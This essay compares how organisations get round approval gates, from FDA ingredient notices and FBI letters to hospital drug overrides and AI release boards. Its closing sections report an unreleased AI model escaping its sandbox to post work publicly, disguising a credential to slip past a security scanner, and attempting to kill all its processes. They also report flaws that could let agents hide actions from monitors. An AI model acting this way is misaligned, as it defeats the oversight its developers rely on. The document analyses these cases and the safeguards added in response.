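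Quincy withdrew the notice in 2015, so the FDA never ruled on it. According to Wired, the FDA wrote to Quincy that it was concerned about the safety of the company's apoaequorin products, partly because of the number of reports. NeuroShake was still on sale when Neltner and Maffini wrote.

None of this proves that apoaequorin is dangerous. Most of the reports were consumer complaints, and people who buy a memory supplement often have memory problems and high blood pressure anyway. The two physicians may have been right, but Quincy used a route that let the company itself decide whether they were.

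The case is a close but imperfect example of shifting, because American law requires notice of a new supplement ingredient, not approval, so an FDA objection is weaker than a refused licence. An objection does mean that the agency thinks the company's evidence is inadequate, and the agency can act against a supplement on that ground. The shake contained the same protein, also taken by mouth, so any objection to the protein itself applied to the shake too. On paper, the move took Quincy to a stricter standard, since a food ingredient needs a reasonable certainty of no harm, whereas a new supplement ingredient need only be reasonably expected to be safe. But the company could apply the stricter standard itself, which probably made it the easier of the two to meet. The account's main weaknesses are its use of the word "presumably" and its source, campaigners against the GRAS system.

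Neltner and Maffini argue that mandatory review makes a difference. The FDA objects to more than 60% of notices for new supplement ingredients, while fewer than 20% of GRAS notices end in an objection or in a withdrawal that avoids one. The comparison gives their argument some support, but the two groups of applicants differ. One supplement company's notice for a sleep aid was a single page, essentially a cover letter, and the FDA would have objected to it under any system. Companies that volunteer a GRAS notice have chosen to be examined and may have better evidence. An industry lawyer offered another explanation at a conference in 2020, saying that companies could not tell what standard the FDA would apply to supplement ingredients and felt that it had set the bar impossibly high, so they looked for an alternative.

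### What happens to withdrawn notices

When a company does send a GRAS notice, the FDA can reply that it has no questions, or that the notice gives an insufficient basis for the company's conclusion. If the company asks the FDA to stop before it decides, the FDA sends a letter saying it has ceased to evaluate the notice. EDF counted the outcomes for human food as of April 2024, and the FDA's economists published a later count.

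| Outcome | EDF, 26 April 2024 | FDA, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 890 | 924 |
| Withdrawn at the company's request | 192 | 203 |
| Insufficient basis | 17 | 17 |
| Still under review | 64 | 90 |
| Total | 1,163 | 1,234 |

Companies had withdrawn about 11 notices for every one that the FDA rejected. In the 11 months between the two counts, the FDA rejected no more notices, while companies withdrew another 11. It looks as though most companies that run into trouble withdraw before the FDA can reject their notices. They have good reason to, because a rejection goes on the public record, while a withdrawal usually appears there without the reviewers' concerns, which outsiders can get only through a freedom-of-information request. The company may go on selling the substance if it still believes the substance is GRAS.

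EDF's count does not show how many of the 192 withdrawals ended that way. Some companies may have dropped the product, and others may have come back with better evidence. EDF checked only some of the substances to see whether they were on sale. Neltner and Maffini looked at 78 notices withdrawn between 2014 and 2021, which covered 46 distinct substances, and found that companies were marketing 13 of these substances as supplement ingredients. This is limited evidence about ordinary food. So the displacement here, meaning the share of refused or abandoned activity that reappeared by another route, is unknown.

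In one well-documented case, a Japanese company, Pharma Foods, wanted to add GABA, a chemical that the brain uses to calm nerve activity, to drinks, sweets and chewing gum. Maffini and Neltner obtained the correspondence for *Broken GRAS* under the freedom-of-information law. After the company's first notice, in 2008, FDA scientists pointed out that people might consume more GABA than toxicologists considered safe. The notice also relied on unpublished studies and on untranslated studies in Japanese. Pharma Foods withdrew the notice in January 2009.

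The company tried again in August 2015 with a revised list of foods and 100 milligrams per serving. The reviewers found "critical data gaps". They had no adequate studies of pregnant women or young children, and too little data on people who take medicine for high blood pressure. Pharma Foods withdrew in November, telling the agency that it needed time for further studies and hoped eventually to reapply. Maffini and Neltner found no later notice, and the company was still advertising GABA as an ingredient for food.

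The second notice was a fairly serious attempt to fix the problems with the first. The company then sold GABA on its own authority while the questions remained open. FDA scientists had found that nobody had done the studies needed to settle whether GABA was harmful. They had not found that it was, and they noted that the literature reported no specific ill effects in pregnant women or children. Under an approval system, the lack of those studies would have been enough to keep GABA out of food.

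In 2021 a federal district court ruled that the FDA could lawfully let companies make these decisions without telling it. The court agreed with the agency, in part, that a rise in voluntary notices since 2016 was a sign that the programme was working. EDF disagreed but did not appeal.

### The rule proposed in August 2026

On 11 August 2026 the FDA proposed to make the notices compulsory. As part of its justification, it cited cases, such as tara flour and caffeinated alcoholic drinks, in which it had learned of a doubtful ingredient only after products were on sale or people had fallen ill. The public can comment until 9 December 2026, and the details may change.

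The law firm Covington summarises the main terms in *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026). A company that concludes a substance is GRAS would have to send the FDA a notice, unless the agency has already cleared that use or another exception applies. The agency would take up to 45 days to decide whether the notice was complete enough to file, then 180 days to review it, with up to two 90-day extensions.

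The proposed rule would also make withdrawing a notice much less attractive. At present a withdrawal has no regulatory consequences. *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that under the proposal a company would not have met its duty to notify if the FDA stopped evaluating its notice for any reason.

Under the rule, the company would still decide whether its ingredient was safe, and it could start selling before it notified the FDA and continue during the review. It would meet its duty to notify once the FDA filed the notice, even if the agency later judged its evidence insufficient. Failing to send a notice would not by itself break food law. The FDA would only take the omission into account when choosing which substances already on the market to examine.

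For one year after the rule took effect, companies could send a short submission for ingredients already on sale, naming the substance and its uses but giving no safety data. This option would not cover any use that the FDA had already found to lack a sufficient basis. It would cover uses for which the company had withdrawn its notice, as long as the company gave the old notice's file number.

Had the rule been in force in 2013, Quincy would have had to send the FDA a notice for its shake, and withdrawing it in 2015 would have put the company in breach. Quincy could still have gone on selling the shake, but the FDA would have been more likely to follow up. If apoaequorin is still in food when a final rule takes effect, Quincy could use the short submission and quote the number of its withdrawn notice. For a substance like this, that number may be the most useful item on the form, because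 the agency's staff could use it to look up what worried them in 2015 and then demand a full notice. None of this applies to Quincy's supplement, because, as Gibson Dunn points out, ingredients for use in supplements fall outside the GRAS notice system.

Ronholm and Hansen (2026), in *A Regulatory Mirage*, a critique for the American consumer group Consumer Reports, argue that the rule would keep the main faults of the old system. They expect that some companies will not report ingredients they have kept secret, because the penalty for not reporting is so light. They also fear that companies will rush products onto the market to qualify for the short submission. According to Covington, the product would have to be on sale before the rule took effect, so any rush would have to happen before then, not during the year that follows. Their objection about enforcement is harder to answer, because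 a company with a weak safety case has the most to lose from sending a notice and would face little more than a place further up the FDA's list if it sent none.

The FDA says it has gone as far as it can and lacks the authority to require approval for GRAS substances. Ronholm and Hansen cite a legal analysis to the contrary, while Gibson Dunn mentions opposing commentary that the agency may lack even the power to demand notices. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has asked Congress for more authority. Until Congress acts, the exemption from approval will probably survive, and officials repeated in October that the rule would preserve it, according to Sherman (2026), *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*.

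### National security letters

The FBI's conduct in one investigation in 2006 fits the four conditions for a shift better than any of the food cases, although the approval requirement protected civil liberties rather than physical safety.

An FBI agent who wanted business records for a terrorism or espionage investigation could apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The court sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side, but its judges are independent of the FBI and can refuse. For certain telephone, internet, bank and credit records, the FBI could instead send the company a national security letter. A senior FBI official certifies that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation, and no judge sees the letter beforehand. The FBI can usually forbid the company to tell its customer. Under both laws, the FBI may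 not investigate an American solely for activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech, worship or peaceful assembly.

*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Section 215 Orders for Business Records* (2008), by the Justice Department's Inspector General, describes an investigation in which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court twice declined to approve the FBI's request. The court considered the facts too thin and thought the request implicated the target's First Amendment rights. The FBI then issued national security letters in the same investigation, based on the same facts.

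The Inspector General questioned whether this was appropriate. The letters were subject to the same First Amendment limit, so the court's objection applied to them as well, yet the FBI had not rechecked whether the investigation rested solely on protected activity. Valerie Caproni, the FBI's general counsel, replied that she disagreed with the court and that its ruling had not changed her belief that the investigation was appropriate.

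Her defence has some merit, because judges can be wrong and the law did not say that a refusal under Section 215 ruled out a national security letter. The published report omits too many facts for outsiders to tell whether she or the court had the better argument. But the government could test that by taking a denied application to a special court of review. By using the letters instead, it decided the question itself after failing to persuade the judges.

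The gaps in the published report also make it hard to compare the records the FBI sought each time, and the letters cover fewer kinds of record than Section 215 does. This matters less because the court doubted the grounds for the request, not the type of record. Those grounds had not changed, and on the new route only FBI staff, who had already made up their minds, examined them.

### Exigent letters

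National security letters had internal checks, which one FBI unit bypassed. A letter from a field office normally went through the agent's supervisor, the office's lawyer, its deputy head and its head, who signed it. Between 2003 and 2006, the Communications Analysis Unit at FBI headquarters replaced these four steps with the signature of one of its own members on an "exigent letter". These letters asked telephone companies for records immediately, citing urgent circumstances, and typically promised that a subpoena would follow.

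The Inspector General counted more than 700 exigent letters in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters and Other Informal Requests for Telephone Records* (2010). Many of them involved no emergency, and in many cases nobody had requested the subpoena promised in the letter. Employees of three telephone companies worked in the offices of the FBI unit that sent the letters, and FBI staff sometimes skipped this step and asked them for records by email, in person or on a sticky note. In 2006, officials signed 11 blanket national security letters to cover records that the unit already had.

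Federal law did include an emergency override, which allowed a telephone company to hand over records voluntarily if it reasonably believed that somebody was in immediate danger of death or serious injury. In its exigent letters, the unit claimed urgency but did not say that anyone was in such danger. It had adapted the letters from a form that the FBI's New York office used for genuinely urgent requests after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

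The unit never asked for the approvals it needed, so this was not a shift that followed a refusal by a court or supervisor. But at each step it skipped, somebody could have asked whether there was an emergency. Because the letters went out with one signature, only the person who wanted the records was left to ask. The FBI banned the letters in March 2007, the same month the Inspector General first reported on them.

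### Barcode scanners in hospitals

Hospitals deliberately put overrides into their equipment because a patient can die while a nurse waits for permission. Hospitals have also let researchers see more clearly how people use these overrides.

Many hospitals check each dose with barcodes. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and software compares them with the doctor's order. If the patient, drug, dose or time does not match, the nurse gets an alert and has to either stop or override the alert. The alert is a small automated refusal, and a nurse who overrides it approves the dose herself.

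For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Ross Koppel, Tosha Wetterneck, Joel Telles and colleagues studied these systems at five hospitals. They shadowed nurses at two of the hospitals and interviewed staff and managers at all five. They sat in on staff meetings about the scanners, took part in one hospital's formal analysis of how the system could fail, and examined override logs. Nurses had overridden alerts for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the medications they charted.

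The researchers identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on a cart, a doorjamb or a ring on their belt, and scanned those instead of the wristband. Others scanned the drugs for several patients in advance and carried them round together. Most of the causes were mundane, such as smudged or torn labels, wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, dead batteries, dropped wireless connections and drugs that came without a barcode. Emergencies were only one of the causes.

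The 10.3% probably includes many correct overrides, because a nurse with a torn label may well be holding the right drug. Koppel and colleagues described errors that workarounds could cause, such as a wrong dose or a wrong drug, but did not measure how many patients were harmed. The figure is also too low because it leaves out workarounds that trigger no alert. When a nurse scans a spare barcode on the doorjamb, the log records a proper check of a patient she may not have identified. A ward where nurses override openly can therefore look worse by this measure than one where they scan spare barcodes.

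### The death at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to fetch a sedative for a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. The doctor had ordered Versed, a brand of midazolam. The hospital kept such drugs in electronic dispensing cabinets, which normally offered a nurse only what a pharmacist had approved for that patient.

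Vaught typed "VE" and found no Versed, because the cabinet listed drugs by their generic names. She switched to the override, which opened a much longer list, typed the same two letters and selected vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, including those needed to breathe. She injected it and left the patient unmonitored. Staff found the woman unresponsive about half an hour later, and she died the next day.

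A pharmacist had approved the midazolam minutes before, according to the federal inspectors who examined the case in 2018. Vaught could therefore have taken it out without an override, but she did not search for the name it was listed under. The override let her take out vecuronium, which no doctor had ordered for the patient and no pharmacist had reviewed. The case is not a shift to a less-supervised route after a refusal, because nobody had refused her anything or considered giving this patient vecuronium.

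Other safeguards also failed. Vecuronium is a powder that a nurse has to mix, whereas Versed is a liquid, and the cap of the vecuronium vial carried a warning that the drug causes paralysis. The patient's waiting area had no barcode scanner. A scan would very probably have produced an alert, though Vaught could have overridden that too.

She said overrides had become part of the daily routine. Vanderbilt had introduced a new electronic records system that autumn, and it caused delays between the records, the pharmacy and the cabinets. In *As a Nurse Faces Prison for a Deadly Error, Her Colleagues Worry* (Kaiser Health News, 2022), Brett Kelman reported her statement that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get round the delays, and that they could not get even a bag of fluids without one. This patient's care alone had involved at least 20 overrides in three days. The hospital's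 medication safety officer testified that the cabinets had had technical problems, but that the hospital had resolved them weeks before the death.

Both accounts could be true. Nurses who have spent weeks overriding the cabinet for every bag of fluids may well keep doing so after engineers have fixed the fault. It is also hard to treat an override as a warning sign when it is the usual way to get a drug. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation. The jury convicted her for failing to notice what she was holding and to watch the patient afterwards. It did not decide how much of the blame belonged to the hospital, where, if she was right, nurses had to override the cabinet to do their jobs.

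Removing the override could harm patients too, because a pharmacist needs time to review an order, and a patient who is bleeding heavily or having a seizure may not be able to wait. Doctors use vecuronium to relax a patient's muscles before they insert a breathing tube, sometimes in an emergency. Lorie Brown, a nurse and lawyer whom Kelman interviewed, thought that no nurse should be able to get it by override. That is reasonable for an ordinary ward cabinet if the hospital keeps a supply at hand for the teams that need it urgently, but it does not follow that overrides should be blocked for every other drug on the list.

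Removing the override would also not have shortened the delays at Vanderbilt. If Vaught described them correctly, nurses without an override would have waited for fluids and painkillers as well as for dangerous drugs. Some would probably have started keeping spare doses in a drawer or borrowing from another patient's supply. A pharmacist would not have reviewed those doses either, and unlike an override, they would have left no entry in the cabinet's log.

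## Release boards at AI companies

Some AI companies require a release board, either within one company or shared between two, to approve a model before it reaches users. This is stricter than ordinary self-approval because the people who want to launch the product do not make the decision. But the companies write the board's rules, and a team that ignores the board has broken a promise without necessarily breaking the law.

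The best-documented release board is the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft shared with OpenAI. In late 2022 Microsoft let Bing users in India try OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 model, apparently without the board's approval. In 2023, according to sworn testimony, OpenAI's chief executive wrongly told a colleague that another model did not need the board's approval. There is no good evidence that the board had refused approval in either case, so neither counts as a shift to a less-supervised route after a refusal. Both are still relevant because someone tried to bypass the board before it could refuse.

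### How the board worked

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn. The two companies set up its procedures in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a product such as a search engine. Staff prepared detailed papers on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, sometimes with help from outside evaluators. The board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own review to check that the safeguards in the finished product worked.

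The paper leaves out who sat on the board, how it made decisions and who could bring a model to it. It also leaves out who judged whether a model had reached a threshold, and what happened if a team went ahead without asking. By contrast, applicants to the FCC know where to apply and what the agency can do to them afterwards.

There is some evidence that the safety board could withhold approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book about OpenAI by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. In the winter of 2022, Altman, the chief executive, told OpenAI's directors, who oversee the whole company and are separate from the safety board, that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. It is unclear whether the safety board had rejected the other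 two or had not ruled on them.

### The test in India

On 23 November 2022 a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled those that journalists and others got from the new Bing when it launched the following February. Microsoft said at the time that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

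In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance team that April, gave a more serious account to the *New York Times* (republished by the NZ Herald). He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. The board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users. He said the board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

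Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. He told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

Microsoft later abandoned the central part of that denial. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) says Microsoft confirmed after the article appeared that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The timing comes from that newspaper alone, but the contradiction with Shaw's statement doesn't depend on it.

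The February 2023 statement is easier to defend. A chat feature that began on earlier models in 2020 could have been running on GPT-4 two years later, and Microsoft did not say which model it was using when the user complained. Shaw's mention of a predecessor is slightly odd, since Microsoft's own paper dates the joint board's procedures to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed. Perhaps the board had only changed its name or membership.

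OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. Tasha McCauley, one of them, heard about it informally after a directors' meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, according to Madhyamam's summary of the *New Yorker* article. Hagey also writes that Altman failed to tell the directors. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who has since left OpenAI, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

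According to the same summary, OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, but nobody told OpenAI's leaders about it at the time. Both can be true if OpenAI staff objected to a proposal for the test and Microsoft then ran it without telling them. In that case, Altman's silence at the meeting counts against him only if he had learned of the test by then.

### Whether anyone refused

More evidence came in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of betraying the company's founding mission as a non-profit. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. TechCrunch's article *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) describes her testimony about India. The accounts disagree on what had happened at the board.

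| Whose account | Reported in | Approval of the Indian test |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | NZ Herald | He was told that Microsoft had not obtained it |
| Microsoft, 2024 | NZ Herald | The test used no OpenAI model (Microsoft later confirmed that it used GPT-4) |
| Hagey's book | *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* | Microsoft tested without it |
| *The New Yorker*, 2026 | Madhyamam | OpenAI advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance |
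| Campbell, 2026 | TechCrunch | Microsoft deployed the model before the board had evaluated it |

Windows Central, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, also reported that Microsoft lacked proper approval from the joint board. Hagey works for that newspaper, so this is probably not a separate confirmation of her reporting.

None of these accounts describes the board considering the test and rejecting it. The *New Yorker* version comes closest, but it describes advice from one of the two partners, not a decision by their joint board. That advice would amount to a refusal only if OpenAI's members could block a release by themselves, and Microsoft's paper does not explain how the board votes. On present evidence, Microsoft never obtained the approval. The case belongs with OceanGate's because both companies failed to go through an approval process, though Microsoft, unlike OceanGate, had helped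 to create the process.

If the board did refuse, the case could instead count as defiance if Microsoft simply carried on, as Swarm did with the FCC, or as a shift to self-approval if it relied on its own product review in place of the joint one. It is not known whether the Indian version went through that product review.

Microsoft could also argue that a small trial in one country was not yet a release. The wording of its 2023 paper makes this hard to argue, because putting the model into Bing for real users looks like exactly the downstream deployment that required a review. But the paper dates from about a year after the test, and the rules may have been looser in 2022.

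### Campbell's argument about precedent

Campbell testified that the model did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to have safety processes that people followed reliably.

She was probably right about the risk. According to Shaw, the version of Bing that launched in early 2023 had gone through review but still produced the same kind of hostile replies that the Indian user had reported. An earlier review might therefore have done little to protect users in India.

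Her point about precedent is also sound. A team that skips a review because it considers its model obviously harmless has carried out the review itself. It may be right most of the time. But if it later develops a dangerous model, it may feel just as sure, and by then it will be used to going ahead without a review.

The best reply to her is that reviews take time, and a limited trial is a sensible way to find faults that testers miss. Microsoft lists gradual release among the ways it managed Bing Chat's risks. This is a reason for the board to approve small trials quickly, but it does not justify a company running them without asking. Bing users in India also did not know they were trying out GPT-4, so they could not choose to be careful with it.

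The board's response probably set a worse precedent than the test. If Kokotajlo is right, its members discovered that Microsoft, one of the board's two founders, had bypassed them, and Microsoft faced no consequences. Swarm, by contrast, lost another approval and later had to pay a penalty after the FCC found out about its launch.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

Press reports sometimes treat the Indian test and a later episode inside OpenAI as the same event. The later episode involved a different model, and Microsoft had no known part in it.

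Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until she left to found a rival company. In a video deposition shown in court in Musk's case on 6 May 2026, she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model for release without the safety board's review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered, "no."

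*The New Yorker* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department at the time, and confirmed that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She then sent the model to the board.

Murati called the difference between Altman and Kwon a "misalignment", which leaves some room for an honest misunderstanding. Altman might have mistaken a remark of Kwon's for a ruling. Murati was under oath, but she runs a competitor and had fallen out with Altman before the directors briefly dismissed him in November 2023. Her testimony on the narrower point, that Kwon had not said what Altman attributed to him, is first-hand because she asked Kwon.

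When Musk's lawyers cited Murati and others in court to attack Altman's credibility, he replied in general terms, saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Neither Altman nor OpenAI appears to have publicly answered Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo. When Kokotajlo and other insiders criticised the company in 2024, a spokeswoman said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", which does not address either episode.

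Nobody had refused approval in this case either. If the legal department had granted an exemption, it would have resembled a food company's decision that its own ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), because the reviewers would never have seen the model.

### Why only one of the bypasses worked

Altman would have needed Murati's cooperation to skip the board with GPT-4 Turbo, and she was senior enough to send the model for review even if he objected. The reason he gave relied on what one named colleague had said, so she could easily check it by asking that colleague.

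Microsoft could run the test in India without anyone else's co-operation, because it ran Bing and OpenAI built its models on Microsoft's computers. The safety board had formal authority, but Indian users could get access to the model without any action by its members. If OpenAI staff did advise against the test, they could not enforce their advice. The board learned of the test only from users' complaints.

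So the board was most effective where someone who took it seriously also controlled the release. This is an inference from two cases, and the GPT-4 Turbo case also depended on luck. A busier or more trusting executive might have accepted Altman's word, and the model would have gone out while everyone below him believed the lawyers had approved it. If the rules had allowed only the board to grant exemptions, and only in writing, Murati would not have needed to enquire.

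Neither episode became public quickly. The people best placed to report a bypassed board had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, because departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a non-disparagement clause. Kokotajlo refused, with about $1.7 million at stake. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop the clause.

### Reviews that cannot refuse

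Some outside reviewers have less power than a release board. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. It can report dangerous abilities to the company, but it cannot forbid a release, so it is not a safety gate.

Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, declined to submit its latest model to the institute. The institute had refused nothing and Anthropic did not need its permission, so the decision was neither a shift nor defiance. Anthropic may have had a good reason, which would affect whether the decision was justified but not how to classify it.

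If developers choose which models to submit, the institute may mostly see the ones they are comfortable showing, much as the FDA sees only the GRAS notices that food companies choose to file. The public then cannot tell whether a model went untested because it was safe enough not to need the test or because its developer preferred not to have it examined.

Ruberry reported fears in Britain that Washington would become the only place where governments review advanced models. Moving from British to American testers would not by itself mean less scrutiny, just as Swarm's permit from New Zealand did not. But outsiders would find it hard to compare British and American testing, and complaints are growing about how little the Trump administration has disclosed of its AI security framework.

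## AI models held back from release and run inside the company

The release board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared decided whether a model could go to users. When a board of this kind says no, the model still sits on the company's computers, and employees can go on using it to write software, run experiments or help build its successor. Internal use may therefore give a developer a way around a refusal. The argument has four steps:

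1. Most safety gates for AI models are at public release.
2. A model that fails there keeps much of its value to the company that built it.
3. Fewer outsiders watch internal use than watch a public product.
4. A stricter gate at release may therefore move use inside the company instead of ending it.

The first three steps are broadly right, although OpenAI now also has a check on internal use. The evidence for the last step, the shift to internal use, is thin. In the cases that became public in 2026, staff were usually running the model before anyone decided whether to release it. The only case that might be a shift is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved that September, and OpenAI's reported statements don't make clear whether employees kept using it.

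### Gates at release and gates before internal use

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company wanted models to be safe both in internal use and after release, but "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar" (quoted in Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). A higher bar for release is reasonable because a public model reaches far more people, some of whom mean harm. It also means that a model can fail the release standard and still pass whatever standard applies to internal use.

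OpenAI now has a standard for internal use. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document dated 3 September for the model that preceded GPT-6.1 Astra, lists safeguards for internal deployment. Two of these are monitoring of everything a model does during a task, including its written reasoning, and "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend. "Blocking" presumably means that a model that fails the evaluation is not used internally, in which case the evaluation is a safety gate.

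OpenAI runs that gate itself, so internal use is a self-approval route, but OpenAI also made the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra's release itself. A developer that keeps a model inside the company therefore avoids scrutiny from the users, journalists and independent testers who examine public products, rather than an outside veto like the FCC's over Swarm.

### What a withheld model is worth

AI companies use their own models heavily. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. A better model speeds up this work whether or not the company releases it.

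Developers also get the benefit of a model before its release. OpenAI rolled out GPT-6 Astra to its own staff weeks before launch. Internal use normally comes before release, which complicates the fourth step of the argument, because a refusal at release can't move a model into internal use if it is already there. The refusal could only make the company use the model internally for longer, or more heavily, than it otherwise would. To measure that, outsiders would need to know when internal use of each model began, how many people used it and when it ended, but OpenAI's account is little more precise than "weeks before launch".

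A model that is refused release keeps only part of its value to the company. It earns nothing from subscribers, and the fault that blocked its release may annoy employees just as much. An assistant that misreports what it has done is of limited use to an engineer. Still, a company that knows about a fault can work around it, for example by giving the model harmless tasks or having someone check the results.

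OpenAI may have considered doing this deliberately. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes one observer's paraphrase of the company's policy. According to the paraphrase, if OpenAI discovered that its models were misaligned, it would reserve the right to keep using them internally for safety research, under tight restrictions or with trusted users only. The observer called this only a "seeming policy statement". If OpenAI did this after refusing to release such a model, this would meet the first three conditions for a shift, and the fourth would depend on how tight the restrictions were.

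### Who watches internal use

Users of a public model notice odd behaviour and complain, as Bing users did in India, but when a model is used only inside a company, only employees and invited outsiders can do this. American state laws so far require developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but set no minimum standard for managing them.

Invited outsiders can find serious problems. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI systems, found several new vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating other software, could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every flaw affecting its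 production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

Employees are the other source of warnings. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a letter that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to Altman on 29 October about OpenAI's recent security incidents and its treatment of staff. Citing the *New York Times*, the members wrote that two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that only quick testing would keep the release on schedule.

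The letter also asks about three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, reportedly after it found disappearing messages in their chats with a researcher then at Redwood. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, but the three say they never gave anyone outside the company anything confidential. Whoever is right, other employees are now likely to be more careful about talking to outside evaluators.

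A model kept inside the company can have fewer outside observers without being less supervised overall. If OpenAI monitors every step its models take for employees, it may know more about internal use than about what its customers do. Restricting a model to internal use can also address the reason it was refused. If reviewers refuse a model because strangers might use it to plan a chemical attack, that objection mostly disappears when only vetted staff have access. An objection that the model ignores instructions would remain, because it would ignore employees' instructions too.

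### The long-horizon model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, designed to work on its own for very long periods, had disproved a conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 20 July, reports that during limited use inside the company the same model repeatedly got round restrictions that earlier models had respected or failed to overcome.

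In one evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and report the result only on the company's internal chat. The public benchmark's rules required participants to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those rules instead. It spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its method publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. On another occasion, the model disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner and openly described what it was doing.

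OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. The monitor can pause a session and alert the employee in charge, who decides whether the model may continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on the machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The low rating is fair for the damage done, but less so for what the model attempted. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July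 it had seen no serious evasion in several weeks of renewed use.

The pause was a refusal of internal use itself, and OpenAI responded by repairing the model and examining it again. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone had already refused the model for public release. This case is therefore not a shift to a less-supervised route, and it counts against the idea that developers treat internal use as exempt from safety objections.

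The GitHub incident supports the point about outside watchers. OpenAI disclosed it at least ten weeks after it happened, by Transformer's reckoning, and had already ended the pause by then. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon saw it as a good sign for safety that the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though doing so slowed its own progress. Roon has a point, and the remark also shows how much staff valued a model that no customer could use. But OpenAI alone decided when the repaired model was safe enough to bring back.

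### The Hugging Face incident

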